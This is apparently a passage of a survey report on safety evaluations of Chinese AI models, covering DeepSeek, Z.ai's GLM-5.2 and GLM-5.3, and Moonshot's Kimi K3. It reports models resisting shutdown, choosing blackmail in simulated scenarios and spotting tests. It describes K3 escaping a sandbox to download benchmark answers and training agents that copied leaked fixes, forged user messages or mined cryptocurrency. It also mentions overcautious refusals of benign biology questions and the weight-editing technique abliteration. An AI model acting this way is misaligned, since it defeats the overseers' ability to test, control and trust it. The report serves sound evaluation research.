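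An agent may also be right to ignore a suspicious shutdown message, because an outsider could easily sabotage an agent that obeyed every one. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, therefore gave agents a tool to check whether a shutdown request carried a valid signature. They inserted requests at ten points in recorded agent sessions and tested seven models in six scenarios. The highest rate of resistance was 11.7%, for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B on a set of command-line tasks, and no model complied fully in every scenario.

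That rate is not directly comparable with Fangcun's 39%, because a verified request to stop is clearer than a warning. It still suggests that Fangcun found an unusually strong form of a common problem. The Straits Times does not report how many times Fangcun ran each test or whether the model could check where the warning came from. Both would affect how much weight the 39% deserves.

A smaller uncertainty is which version of V4.1 Flash Fangcun tested. It ran its tests through DeepSeek's public API from 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek did not release the 1017 version until 17 October. The earlier runs may have tested older models for comparison, or some of the results may describe an earlier version of V4.1 Flash.

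### Signs that the models recognise tests

Fangcun warned that V4.1 Flash-1017 often seemed to detect that it was being evaluated, so its behaviour in ordinary use might differ. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, had earlier found that V4 Pro's reasoning described a test scenario as probably fictional, as South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* reported in June 2026. The laboratory concluded that within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as US models did.

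*SayDo* (2026) is a benchmark in which language models control robots. In 255 of 660 hazardous episodes (39%), V4.1 Flash's written reasoning showed that the model suspected it was being tested. The rate changed little when the researchers classified the reasoning differently. A broader definition gave 42%, and a different AI classifier using that definition gave 40%.

V4.1 Flash also suspected a test in 31% of harmless episodes, so danger was not the main clue. The model may have been reacting to the artificial setting. The rate ranged from 9% to 61% across the six groups of hazardous tasks, so better-designed scenarios could probably reduce it. All these figures count only suspicions that the model wrote down.

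This could bias Fangcun's results in either direction. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, in which case it would interfere with shutdown more often in real use. It may also treat the scenario as a game in which disabling a program harms nobody, and real use would then produce less interference than the test did.

The comparison with earlier V4 models has a similar problem. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Neo Research used a version of an Anthropic test in which a fictional situation threatens a model's goals or continued operation. Fangcun's blackmail scenarios may be of the same familiar type. If V4.1 Flash-1017 recognises them more often than V4 did, that could explain some of its apparent improvement.

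### Why Fangcun's report is unusual

Chinese organisations test Chinese models but rarely publish bad results that name the developer. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT, a government-affiliated research institute, evaluated 15 models in July 2025, including two from DeepSeek. It has found serious risks in its tests of Chinese models but has mostly kept the models anonymous, so customers usually can't tell whether the findings apply to the model they use.

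Outsiders know even less about DeepSeek's own tests for dangerous capabilities. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that the company had tested its models internally for such risks. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, report that the scope and timing of the tests are unknown, and attribute Chinese companies' silence to Beijing's caution about AI risks. DeepSeek may have run similar tests on V4 and V4.1, but no results are public.

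Fangcun named both the developer and the exact version, but it was careful about how it presented the findings. Its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told Global Times that the evaluation did not mean Fangcun had found problems specific to DeepSeek, and that the aim was to draw attention to difficulties that large models share. That is reasonable given the results for other models, but it is also safer than singling out a leading national company.

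Fangcun received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, but it has an interest in the subject because it markets itself as a third-party evaluator and Li argues that the industry needs more of them. Li also says that outsiders have more opportunity to scrutinize open-weight models than closed ones. Fangcun tested through the public API, as it could have done with a closed model, so it did not use that advantage.

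Testing without DeepSeek's cooperation made Fangcun more independent but prevented it from testing the update before release. In the week after 17 October, while Fangcun was still running its tests, V4.1 Flash-1017 was the most-used model on OpenRouter, processing about 33.6 trillion tokens there.

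## Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

In July 2026 CAISI published security tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, of a kind missing from its page on DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, and no public hijacking attack worked on it. But it never refused to develop an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) when the user stated no malicious purpose, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than US models did. According to NIST, Z.ai had reported no results of its own for cyber capability, agent security or safeguards.

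### What Z.ai reported

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list its shares. Willison (2026) reports in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that Z.ai gave subscribers GLM-5.2 on 13 June and released the weights three days later. The model has 753 billion parameters and fills 1.51 terabytes, so few people could run it at home, but a company with a few server racks could. Z.ai chose the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter the model for almost any purpose.

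CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, a month after Z.ai released the weights. The table compares CAISI's findings with Z.ai's claims.

| Subject | Reported by Z.ai | Found by CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Strongest open-source model on standard benchmarks, roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Probably the strongest open-weight model, but well below Opus 4.6 on a private test |
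| Cyber capability | No results | Similar to Opus 4.6 |
| Agent security | No results | Probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models |
| Safeguards | No results | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but helped with exploits and answered more biology questions than US models |

CAISI quotes Z.ai's release post and cites the model's Hugging Face page, which are probably the first two places someone downloading the weights would look. Z.ai could have published a safety result elsewhere that CAISI missed, but it would have been of little use to most downloaders.

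Z.ai seems to have reported its published figures honestly. CAISI reproduced two of them, for GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics competition. The comparison with Opus is more doubtful. GLM-5.2 scored about 75% on SWE-bench Verified, four points below CAISI's earlier result for Opus 4.6, but it trailed by about 18 points on CAISI's private PortBench. Z.ai's claim compared the models at similar token consumption, so CAISI was not testing exactly the same thing. Still, as with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the developer's choice of public benchmarks made the model look closer to the frontier than it was.

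### How good GLM-5.2 is at hacking

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cybersecurity, its closest match was Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The scores below are percentages. CAISI tested versions of the US models without system-level safeguards, so the table compares the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

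| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Sixteen "flags" record how far it gets, from reproducing a crash to running any code an attacker chooses. CAISI reports the share of flags earned, which was 21.4% for GLM-5.2. This is not the share of exploits completed, because a model could earn many of the early flags without taking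 control of the browser.

Other evaluators reached similar conclusions. Britain's AISI found GLM-5.2 the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had tested, and about level with Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular also put it in the range of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but found it less reliable. GLM-5.2 solved none of Irregular's multi-step simulated attacks. It often scouted the target or got through an early stage, then failed to continue.

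A novice who needs the model to do everything would therefore get much less from GLM-5.2 than an expert who can take over when it stalls. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at roughly half the cost. CAISI's scores don't support the claim of similar ability when it comes to hacking, but the low price still matters because an attacker can afford to let the model fail many times.

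### Refusing the stated purpose but not the task

To test GLM-5.2's safeguards against cyber misuse, CAISI wrote 30 single-message requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits, sabotage and evading defences. Each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because the same technical question often has an innocent use. CAISI first sent the requests as they were, then tried 30 public jailbreaks and used whichever worked best on each model.

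GLM-5.2 complied fully with only a small share of the requests, with or without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks also tended to reduce the relevant detail in its answers, perhaps because a prompt convoluted enough to get past a refusal also distracts the model from the question. The year before, CAISI had recorded a much higher compliance rate of 94% for DeepSeek's R1-0528. The two tests used different requests and jailbreaks, but that probably doesn't explain all of such a large difference.

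Thirty requests is a small sample, however, and a model that complied with none of them could still comply with nearly 10% of similar requests. The jailbreaks CAISI used were also already public, so Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to resist them. Automated searches for new jailbreaks, like the one Cisco used on R1, are usually harder to withstand.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten of the ExploitBench tasks and counted how many messages it completed, up to a limit of 300, before it refused or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused. These tasks also ask for exploits, but nobody in them claims to be a criminal.

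GLM-5.2's refusals evidently depend a good deal on how a user describes a task. The model will usually refuse a user who says he wants to break into a company's network, but it may help with the same work if he asks for the exploit without mentioning the network. Real attackers have no reason to declare their purpose, so the 30 requests mainly test protection against careless ones. NIST concludes more cautiously that the safeguards "do not fully prevent assistance" with offensive work that isn't openly framed as malicious.

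It's less clear that GLM-5.2 should have refused the ten tasks. Security teams turn patches into exploits to find out how urgent an update is, and criminals do it to attack people who haven't updated yet. The request may look the same in both cases. Refusing everyone could also hinder defenders such as Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in.

Anthropic can loosen its safeguards for vetted customers only, but Z.ai had to choose one level of permissiveness for everyone who downloads the weights. A fairly permissive choice is defensible for a model that rarely finishes a complex attack, but less so as the model gets better at exploits. Z.ai published no cyber results with GLM-5.2 that would have let outsiders judge whether its choice was reasonable.

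### Biology questions

CAISI's biology test is also private and covers sensitive subjects. GLM-5.2 answered a larger share of the questions than the US models did, but a smaller share than the other Chinese models. It also gave more relevant detail than the US models. As with the cyber requests, jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

Some of the difference may come from the US models' filters, which CAISI left on, while GLM-5.2 had none. The result shows fairly well what a user could get from each model, but it does not show that Z.ai's training was worse than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

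CAISI measured whether GLM-5.2 answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A detailed but flawed protocol could be useless. However, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 within the margin of error on GPQA-Diamond, which includes biology questions, so it would be unwise to assume that it gets sensitive questions wrong.

Neither result shows whether GLM-5.2 could help someone make a biological weapon. That would take a dangerous-capability test, ideally on a version without refusals.

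CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place in every subject it tested, and it describes the safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. One way to suppress those refusals is abliteration, a technique that finds the internal pattern associated with refusing and alters the weights to weaken it. Anyone with the weights and some technical skill can try this on GLM-5.2, and the original model's low compliance rate on the 30 requests would then not be much of a guide to how the altered model responds.

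### Thirty-one public hijacking attacks

The hijacking results are the most encouraging in the assessment. CAISI built a simulated workplace in which the model works as an agent with access to a user's email, calendar and documents. The instructions for each of four malicious tasks could be hidden in an email, a calendar event or a document, which makes 12 combinations.

For each combination, CAISI tried 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios, picked the one that worked best on the model, and measured its success on a fresh set. A real attacker might practise the same way, and the fresh scenarios keep an attack that first succeeded by chance from inflating the score. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

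CAISI also used software that wrote new attacks, tested them on the model and searched for stronger ones. Z.ai could not have trained against these attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models. CAISI ran this search five times for each model but used only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, so the ranking is less certain than the result for public attacks.

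The closed US models again had their filters on, which may account for part of their lead. GLM-5.2 had no added filters, and neither did the other Chinese models in the assessment, including a DeepSeek V4 model and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, so GLM-5.2's advantage over them probably comes from training. Because the protection is in the weights, everyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets it.

Users also have little reason to remove a model's resistance to hijacking. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack may strip out a model's refusals, but a company that uses an agent to read its email does not want the agent to obey strangers. Training a model to resist hijacking is perhaps the most worthwhile kind of safety training for an open-weight developer, and Z.ai seems to have done it fairly well. Z.ai did not report the result, even though it would have been good publicity.

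### SaferAI's test of the public service

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's public service, while CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers. SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused no offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses). Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

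SaferAI's finding of no refusals does not necessarily contradict CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests. SaferAI was measuring ability, and such tasks normally ask a model to solve a technical problem without stating a criminal purpose. They are closer to CAISI's ten exploit tasks, none of which GLM-5.2 refused. The biology results are harder to compare. CAISI recorded some refusals and SaferAI none, but a dual-use task may be much less alarming than the questions CAISI chose.

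Comparing the two set-ups is useful because Z.ai could run filters on its service that CAISI's tests would not have detected. CAISI had warned that tests through Z.ai's API might give different results, especially for safeguards. It also used a compressed version of the weights that seems to be the one Z.ai serves to customers, so a large difference in refusals would have pointed to a filter. There was no large difference on cyber tasks with no stated malicious purpose, so either Z.ai had no filter for this kind of work or the filter let all of it through.

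Z.ai's service therefore had no visible protection against that kind of misuse beyond what the weights themselves provide. FAR.AI's jailbreak tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's API suggested the same of DeepSeek's service. Z.ai may still filter openly criminal requests, but SaferAI's tasks would not have triggered such a filter. The simplest way to find out would be to send CAISI's 30 requests to the service and compare the answers with those from the weights.

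Henry Papadatos of SaferAI summarized the result as "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." He means that a somewhat weaker model that helps everyone can be more dangerous than a stronger one that refuses. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.7 illustrate this for cyberattacks, at least when the attacker can't get around Anthropic's safeguards. Those safeguards probably also block some legitimate security researchers, since they kept Opus 4.7 from finishing a benchmark.

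### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

When Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August, it said it would instead hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Until then, only selected security partners would have access, in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.

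Z.ai had deliberately created much of the risk by training GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments. This time it also published cyber scores. GLM-5.3 solved 84.5% of CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which Z.ai presented as better than the results of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it came third behind those two models.

GLM-5.3 is much closer to the frontier at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which is harder. In the comparison DeepSeek published in September, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied on CyberGym, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than twice as many tasks on ExploitGym, another test of writing exploits. This partly supports Z.ai's description of GLM-5.3 as a shield for open-source software, since defenders mostly need to find flaws so they can fix them. But an attacker skilled enough to write his own exploits would also benefit from the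 flaws it finds.

The cyber scores are more than Z.ai disclosed for GLM-5.2, but they show what GLM-5.3 can do, not what it will refuse. Axios' account of the launch includes no results for refusals, jailbreaks, hijacking or biology, and describes the safety testing as still to come. The findings from those two weeks would have suited a system card. They would be especially useful if they showed whether GLM-5.3 still helps with exploits as readily as GLM-5.2 did.

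Two weeks could be enough for Z.ai to add some refusal training or for partners to fix the worst flaws the model had found. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. By September DeepSeek was treating GLM-5.3 as an open-source rival, so Z.ai probably released the weights.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Brockman has an obvious commercial interest in discouraging open competitors, but his point about speed is reasonable because a two-week delay gives most organisations little time to update their software.

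*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be greater than the threat, since government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome on ExploitBench. That result is weak evidence about the threat from GLM-5.3, a different model trained specifically in these skills. An outside test of GLM-5.3 itself, like CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, would be much better evidence.

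### The list of vulnerabilities

Z.ai opened a public disclosure site on the day it announced GLM-5.3. The company claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high, in software including the Linux kernel and widely used VMware and Apache projects. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers with a GLM model. Z.ai later removed the public list in favour of state databases.

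The list was valuable evidence about capability, though not a safety test, because outsiders could check it. A project's maintainers can confirm whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious. If most of the 2,400 flaws met that standard, they would show that Z.ai's models were more useful to defenders, and more dangerous if misused, than a benchmark score alone could establish. Maintainers would soon have said so if many were duplicates or false alarms. Without the list, the total is much harder to verify.

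Taking such a list down can be reasonable, because publishing details of a flaw before there is a fix helps attackers, and researchers normally tell the maintainers privately first. Moving the records to a state database need not harm anyone if the maintainers hear about each flaw just as quickly. But if they hear later, the Chinese government would know about weaknesses in software used worldwide before the people who could repair them, and its security services could exploit the delay. The removal does not show that this has happened. Z.ai could answer much of the concern by publishing when it told the maintainers and the state about each flaw that now has a fix.

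## Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), reports many benchmark results for coding, office work, scientific research and vision, but none for safety. The closest it comes to a safety disclosure is a warning about "excessive proactiveness" in its list of limitations. Moonshot says it trained K3 with an emphasis on long, difficult tasks, so the model may make unexpected decisions when it meets a small problem or an unclear instruction. Moonshot advises users who need an agent to stay within firm limits to write those limits into the agent's instructions. The warning is candid and useful, but Moonshot gave no figures for how often K3 oversteps or how well such instructions restrain it.

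Moonshot did not disclose in the post whether K3 has any safeguards, but it reported on other companies' safeguards because they interfered with its comparisons. Anthropic's Fable 5 switched to a fallback on 35% of the tasks in one coding benchmark, and OpenAI's cyber filter activated on 10% of the tasks in another.

The technical report, also called *Kimi K3* (2026), came out with the weights on 27 July. Its abstract lists evaluations of coding, agent tasks, knowledge, reasoning and vision, but does not mention safety. When an outside firm reported a jailbreak, Moonshot replied that the model generally refused such requests at a high rate in the company's own evaluations, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*. This reply is too general to be a safety disclosure because it gives no figure for the refusal rate and does not describe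 the test.

The main outside evidence on K2 Thinking, the reasoning model that Moonshot released in November 2025, is an evaluation by CAISI, a US government body. CAISI cites no safety results from Moonshot. This is weak evidence that none existed, because CAISI does not discuss Moonshot's other claims about the model either.

### CAISI's evaluation of K2 Thinking

CAISI tested K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks of hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. It called K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench the two models tied at 40%, far below GPT-5's 73.5%. The improvement seems more than modest on CVE-Bench, the other hacking benchmark, where K2 Thinking solved 50.5% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 36.7%. K2 Thinking slightly outscored GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics competitions.

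CAISI published no results for K2 Thinking on refusals, jailbreaks or agent hijacking, although it had reported on jailbreaks and hijacking for DeepSeek's models less than three months earlier. Its only test of what the model would say, rather than what it could do, was for Chinese government narratives. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, much like R1-0528, but it agreed with only 7% in English and fewer in Spanish and Arabic.

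The missing tests probably affected few people. A month after its release, K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same point, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. CAISI published its findings on 12 December, five weeks after Moonshot released the weights, so the findings could not have influenced the release.

### Eleven days in July

Outsiders had a chance to report on K3 before its weights came out. Moonshot offered the model through its apps and API from 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

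It is unclear whether Moonshot cooperated. The institutes mention no help from the company and say only that K3's "hosting setup" led them to run a selective set of tests. They probably used a hosted copy, since the weights were not yet public. Anyone could buy access through Moonshot's API, so the institutes did not need special permission.

Moonshot set its release deadline before the institutes published anything, and it met that deadline. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists 27 July as the release date. Four days would have been enough to postpone the release, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 the following month, but hardly enough to retrain and retest such a large model. The institutes made no recommendation about the weights, and Moonshot did not publicly explain whether their findings influenced its decision.

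Whether the findings justified a delay depends on which models K3 is compared with. At hacking, it was well behind the best closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model in this field. An attacker who wanted a model that nobody could monitor or withdraw would therefore gain something from K3's release. Moonshot later adopted a more permissive standard. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said that it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. K3 would have easily met this standard, as would any open model slightly weaker than the best closed one, even if it was far more dangerous than every other downloadable model.

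### Exploits and a simulated company network

The institutes gave K3 two tests. ExploitBench is the set of 41 Chrome flaws that CAISI also used on GLM-5.2, and "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
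| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Exploits that could run any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Step reached in the network attack, on average | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | – | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3 earned its 32% entirely by completing earlier stages. It completed no full exploits in 41 tasks, though it might still be able to, since a model that succeeded on 7% of such tasks would have about a 5% chance of failing all 41. But the gap between zero and 20 is much too large to be luck. Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name the US models behind the averages.

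The simulated network has about 20 machines, and the institutes estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to get through it. TechInformed describes the 32 steps as checkpoints running from scouting the network to stealing data. Later checkpoints take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so by reaching step 17, K3 typically did less than half the work.

K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can do the whole task. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate could be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. The institutes allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, which would cost at most $1,500 at Moonshot's launch prices, assuming every token was billed at the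 higher output rate.

In a real company, however, the failed attempts might well alert someone. The simulation had no defenders or defensive software, and K3 was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The designers had also built in a route to the end, and K3 started with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limit their conclusion to attacks on "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" in which a person gets K3 into the network and directs it to attack. Many small businesses have systems like these.

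K3's overall cyber rating is less certain than other models' ratings because the institutes calculated it from ExploitBench alone. K3 might do better or worse at kinds of hacking that ExploitBench does not test.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so much worse at hacking than on general benchmarks. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so K3 would have had few advanced hacking answers to learn from. This is possible, but the scores are equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that Moonshot put less effort into cyber training than Z.ai did for GLM-5.3.

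### What the safeguards did

While measuring K3's capabilities, the institutes found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or the network attack. They did not report a separate refusal test with openly malicious requests, like the one CAISI had given GLM-5.2, so K3 might still refuse a user who states a criminal purpose.

If the institutes used K3 through Moonshot's API, any filter on the API also let these tasks through.

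The US closed models ran without their system-level safeguards, as in CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's hacking ability, so the scores compare the models' capabilities. In the public versions, those safeguards may block much of the ability that produced the 76.2% score. K3 could therefore help some attackers more than a stronger American model would, as SaferAI argued about GLM-5.2.

### An audit of refusals and honesty

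*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) covers much of what the institutes left out. Ajay Agarwal, the only named author, published it through Anzen Research on 10 August, two weeks after the weights came out. The audit gives no information about his background. It links to public test logs, which matter more than usual for a little-known evaluator, but the logs omit K3's individual answers to the knowledge questions.

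Agarwal ran K3 on Moonshot's own service, with reasoning on and a filter active. He also ran the official weights on the servers of another company, Together, with reasoning off and no filter. The figures below are percentages, except for the honesty scores, which are out of 100.

| Test | K3, Moonshot's service | K3, weights on Together | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
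| Blackmailed someone in a simulated scenario | 4 | 22–26 | 13 | 0 | 98 |
| Honesty when the prompt rewards lying | 94 | 51 | 54 | 85 | 43 |
| Refused harmless requests | 70 | 4 | – | – | – |
| Refused harmful requests | 98 | 86.5 | – | – | – |
| Tried to persuade users to undermine control | 7 | 95 | – | – | – |

K3 behaved much worse on Together's servers, except that it stopped refusing harmless requests. Agarwal rightly concludes that a single score for K3 would be misleading. He attributes the change in refusals to the filter and the change in honesty to the reasoning, but he changed the filter and the reasoning at the same time, so his results cannot separate their effects. He did not test K3's weights with reasoning on and no filter, which would help separate them. Many companies would run the model in that configuration because Moonshot launched K3 with maximum reasoning as the default.

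The filter seems to have been crude. Moonshot's service returned empty answers to 93.1% of a set of biology questions that Agarwal considered benign, though empty answers can also have a technical cause. If a filter caused them, Moonshot was blocking harmless biology questions in August, although the institutes had found no effective barrier to hacking in July. The audit's appendix gives different refusal figures from its main text, so the two refusal rows need particular caution.

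Agarwal also reports a score of 0.048 for jailbreaks, on a scale where zero is safest. The score probably measures responses to plain harmful requests instead, because he used 313 prompts and StrongREJECT, his benchmark, contains 313 such requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.032 on the same test, although FAR.AI had found it easy to jailbreak.

On a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge relevant to weapons, K3 scored 88.9% and GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 85.0%. Because the scores are so close, the test provides little evidence about how much K3 could help someone make a weapon.

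Agarwal read 100 of K3's transcripts himself and found that K3 had identified the scenario as a test in all of them. In 53 it named Anthropic, whose researchers had designed the blackmail scenario, and in 42 it named the published test. AI graders found fewer cases. They agreed that K3 had recognized the test in 69% of transcripts, compared with 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

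K3 had presumably learned about this test from its training data, so its 4% blackmail rate on Moonshot's service is poor evidence of how it would behave in a real office. But recognising a test did not reliably make K3 behave well. On Together's servers, it identified the blackmail scenario in 91% of runs and still chose blackmail in about a quarter. In a scenario where it could let someone die, it identified the test in 98% of runs and never took the harmful action. Testing K3 on new scenarios it could not have read about would be more informative than running these again.

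### The sandbox test and later jailbreaks

On 5 August, the US company Frontier Security announced that K3 had left a sandbox during a cybersecurity test. According to RANE's *China Moonshot AI escapes sandbox during testing* (2026), Frontier ran the test using sandbox software from UK AISI, and K3 got out through a mistake in the network settings. K3 then downloaded the benchmark's answers from the internet instead of solving the task, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). It did not break into anyone else's systems.

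Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, said that K3's lack of guardrails makes it "a very good hacking model", according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. The incident only weakly supports his claim, because copying an answer key through an open connection takes little hacking skill. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over whether to blame the model or the sandbox. Both contributed, since the faulty settings gave K3 internet access and K3 used it to cheat. Moonshot's launch post had warned about this sort of initiative.

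Mindgard, an AI security company, found in July that it could jailbreak Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm into discussing biological weapons and assassinations. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* notes that Mindgard did not establish whether the information would work. Știrile ProTV reports that Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, the day the K3 weights came out, and again about a week later. Mindgard published the problem on 12 September. It says Moonshot got in touch only some time later, after the BBC had asked Moonshot for comment. Moonshot told the BBC that it was reviewing the findings and welcomed outside testing. A faster reply could have helped users of Moonshot's own service, but Moonshot could not recall the K3 weights it had already released.

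Moonshot tried to limit what K3.1 Pro could do as well as what it would agree to do. It removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and reinforcement learning environments. On Moonshot's internal hacking benchmark, the released version scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. If the scores are shares of tasks solved, the odds of success fell from about 9.5 to 1 to about 4.3 to 1. K3.1 Pro still scored higher than K3, and The Indian Express notes that nobody outside Moonshot has verified the results.

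FAR.AI tested the new model's refusals in November. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% under a jailbreak. Moonshot's reduction of the model's cyber ability would at least make some of those answers less useful. The company announced no similar reduction for chemistry or biology, so a user who gets past the refusals may have access to all of the model's knowledge in those fields.

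## What Chinese technical papers report about agents misbehaving in training

Chinese developers publish few safety tests, but several have described their own agents misbehaving during training. DeepSeek reported in September 2026 that its agents had searched for leaked answers, tried to forge messages from users and crashed machines. Nine months earlier, an Alibaba-linked team had reported that an agent in training used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. These accounts appear in papers about training methods and computing infrastructure, where few customers would look for safety information. They cover what engineers happened to notice and mostly omit how often it happened, so readers cannot tell from them which company's models behave worst.

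### Agents that look up the answer

Developers who train agents by reinforcement learning often reward an attempt at a task if it passes a software test. Reward hacking means scoring well on such a task in a way the designers did not intend. Colville gives a well-known example from 2016, when OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game. The agent learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets, which earned more points than finishing the race.

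A coding agent's easiest shortcut is often to find somebody else's solution. Many training tasks use an old copy of a public program with a known bug, so the fix is already online. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives five examples, with excerpts from the agents' reasoning. One agent, asked to fix a bug in the charting library Matplotlib, downloaded the latest version and read the corrected file. An agent that copies the fix passes the test, and training then makes it more likely to copy again.

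Xiaomi removed leftover solutions from the sandboxes, restricted their network access and told the agents not to retrieve existing fixes. It then had a separate "hack agent" search for remaining leaks, closed the ones the agent found and repeated the search until the agent found none in any task. During training, another model compared the attempts and looked for evidence that an agent had relied on a leaked answer. When the model confirmed this, Xiaomi changed the attempt's reward from one to zero.

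The correction matters because training compares attempts with each other:

training signal = reward − average reward of the group

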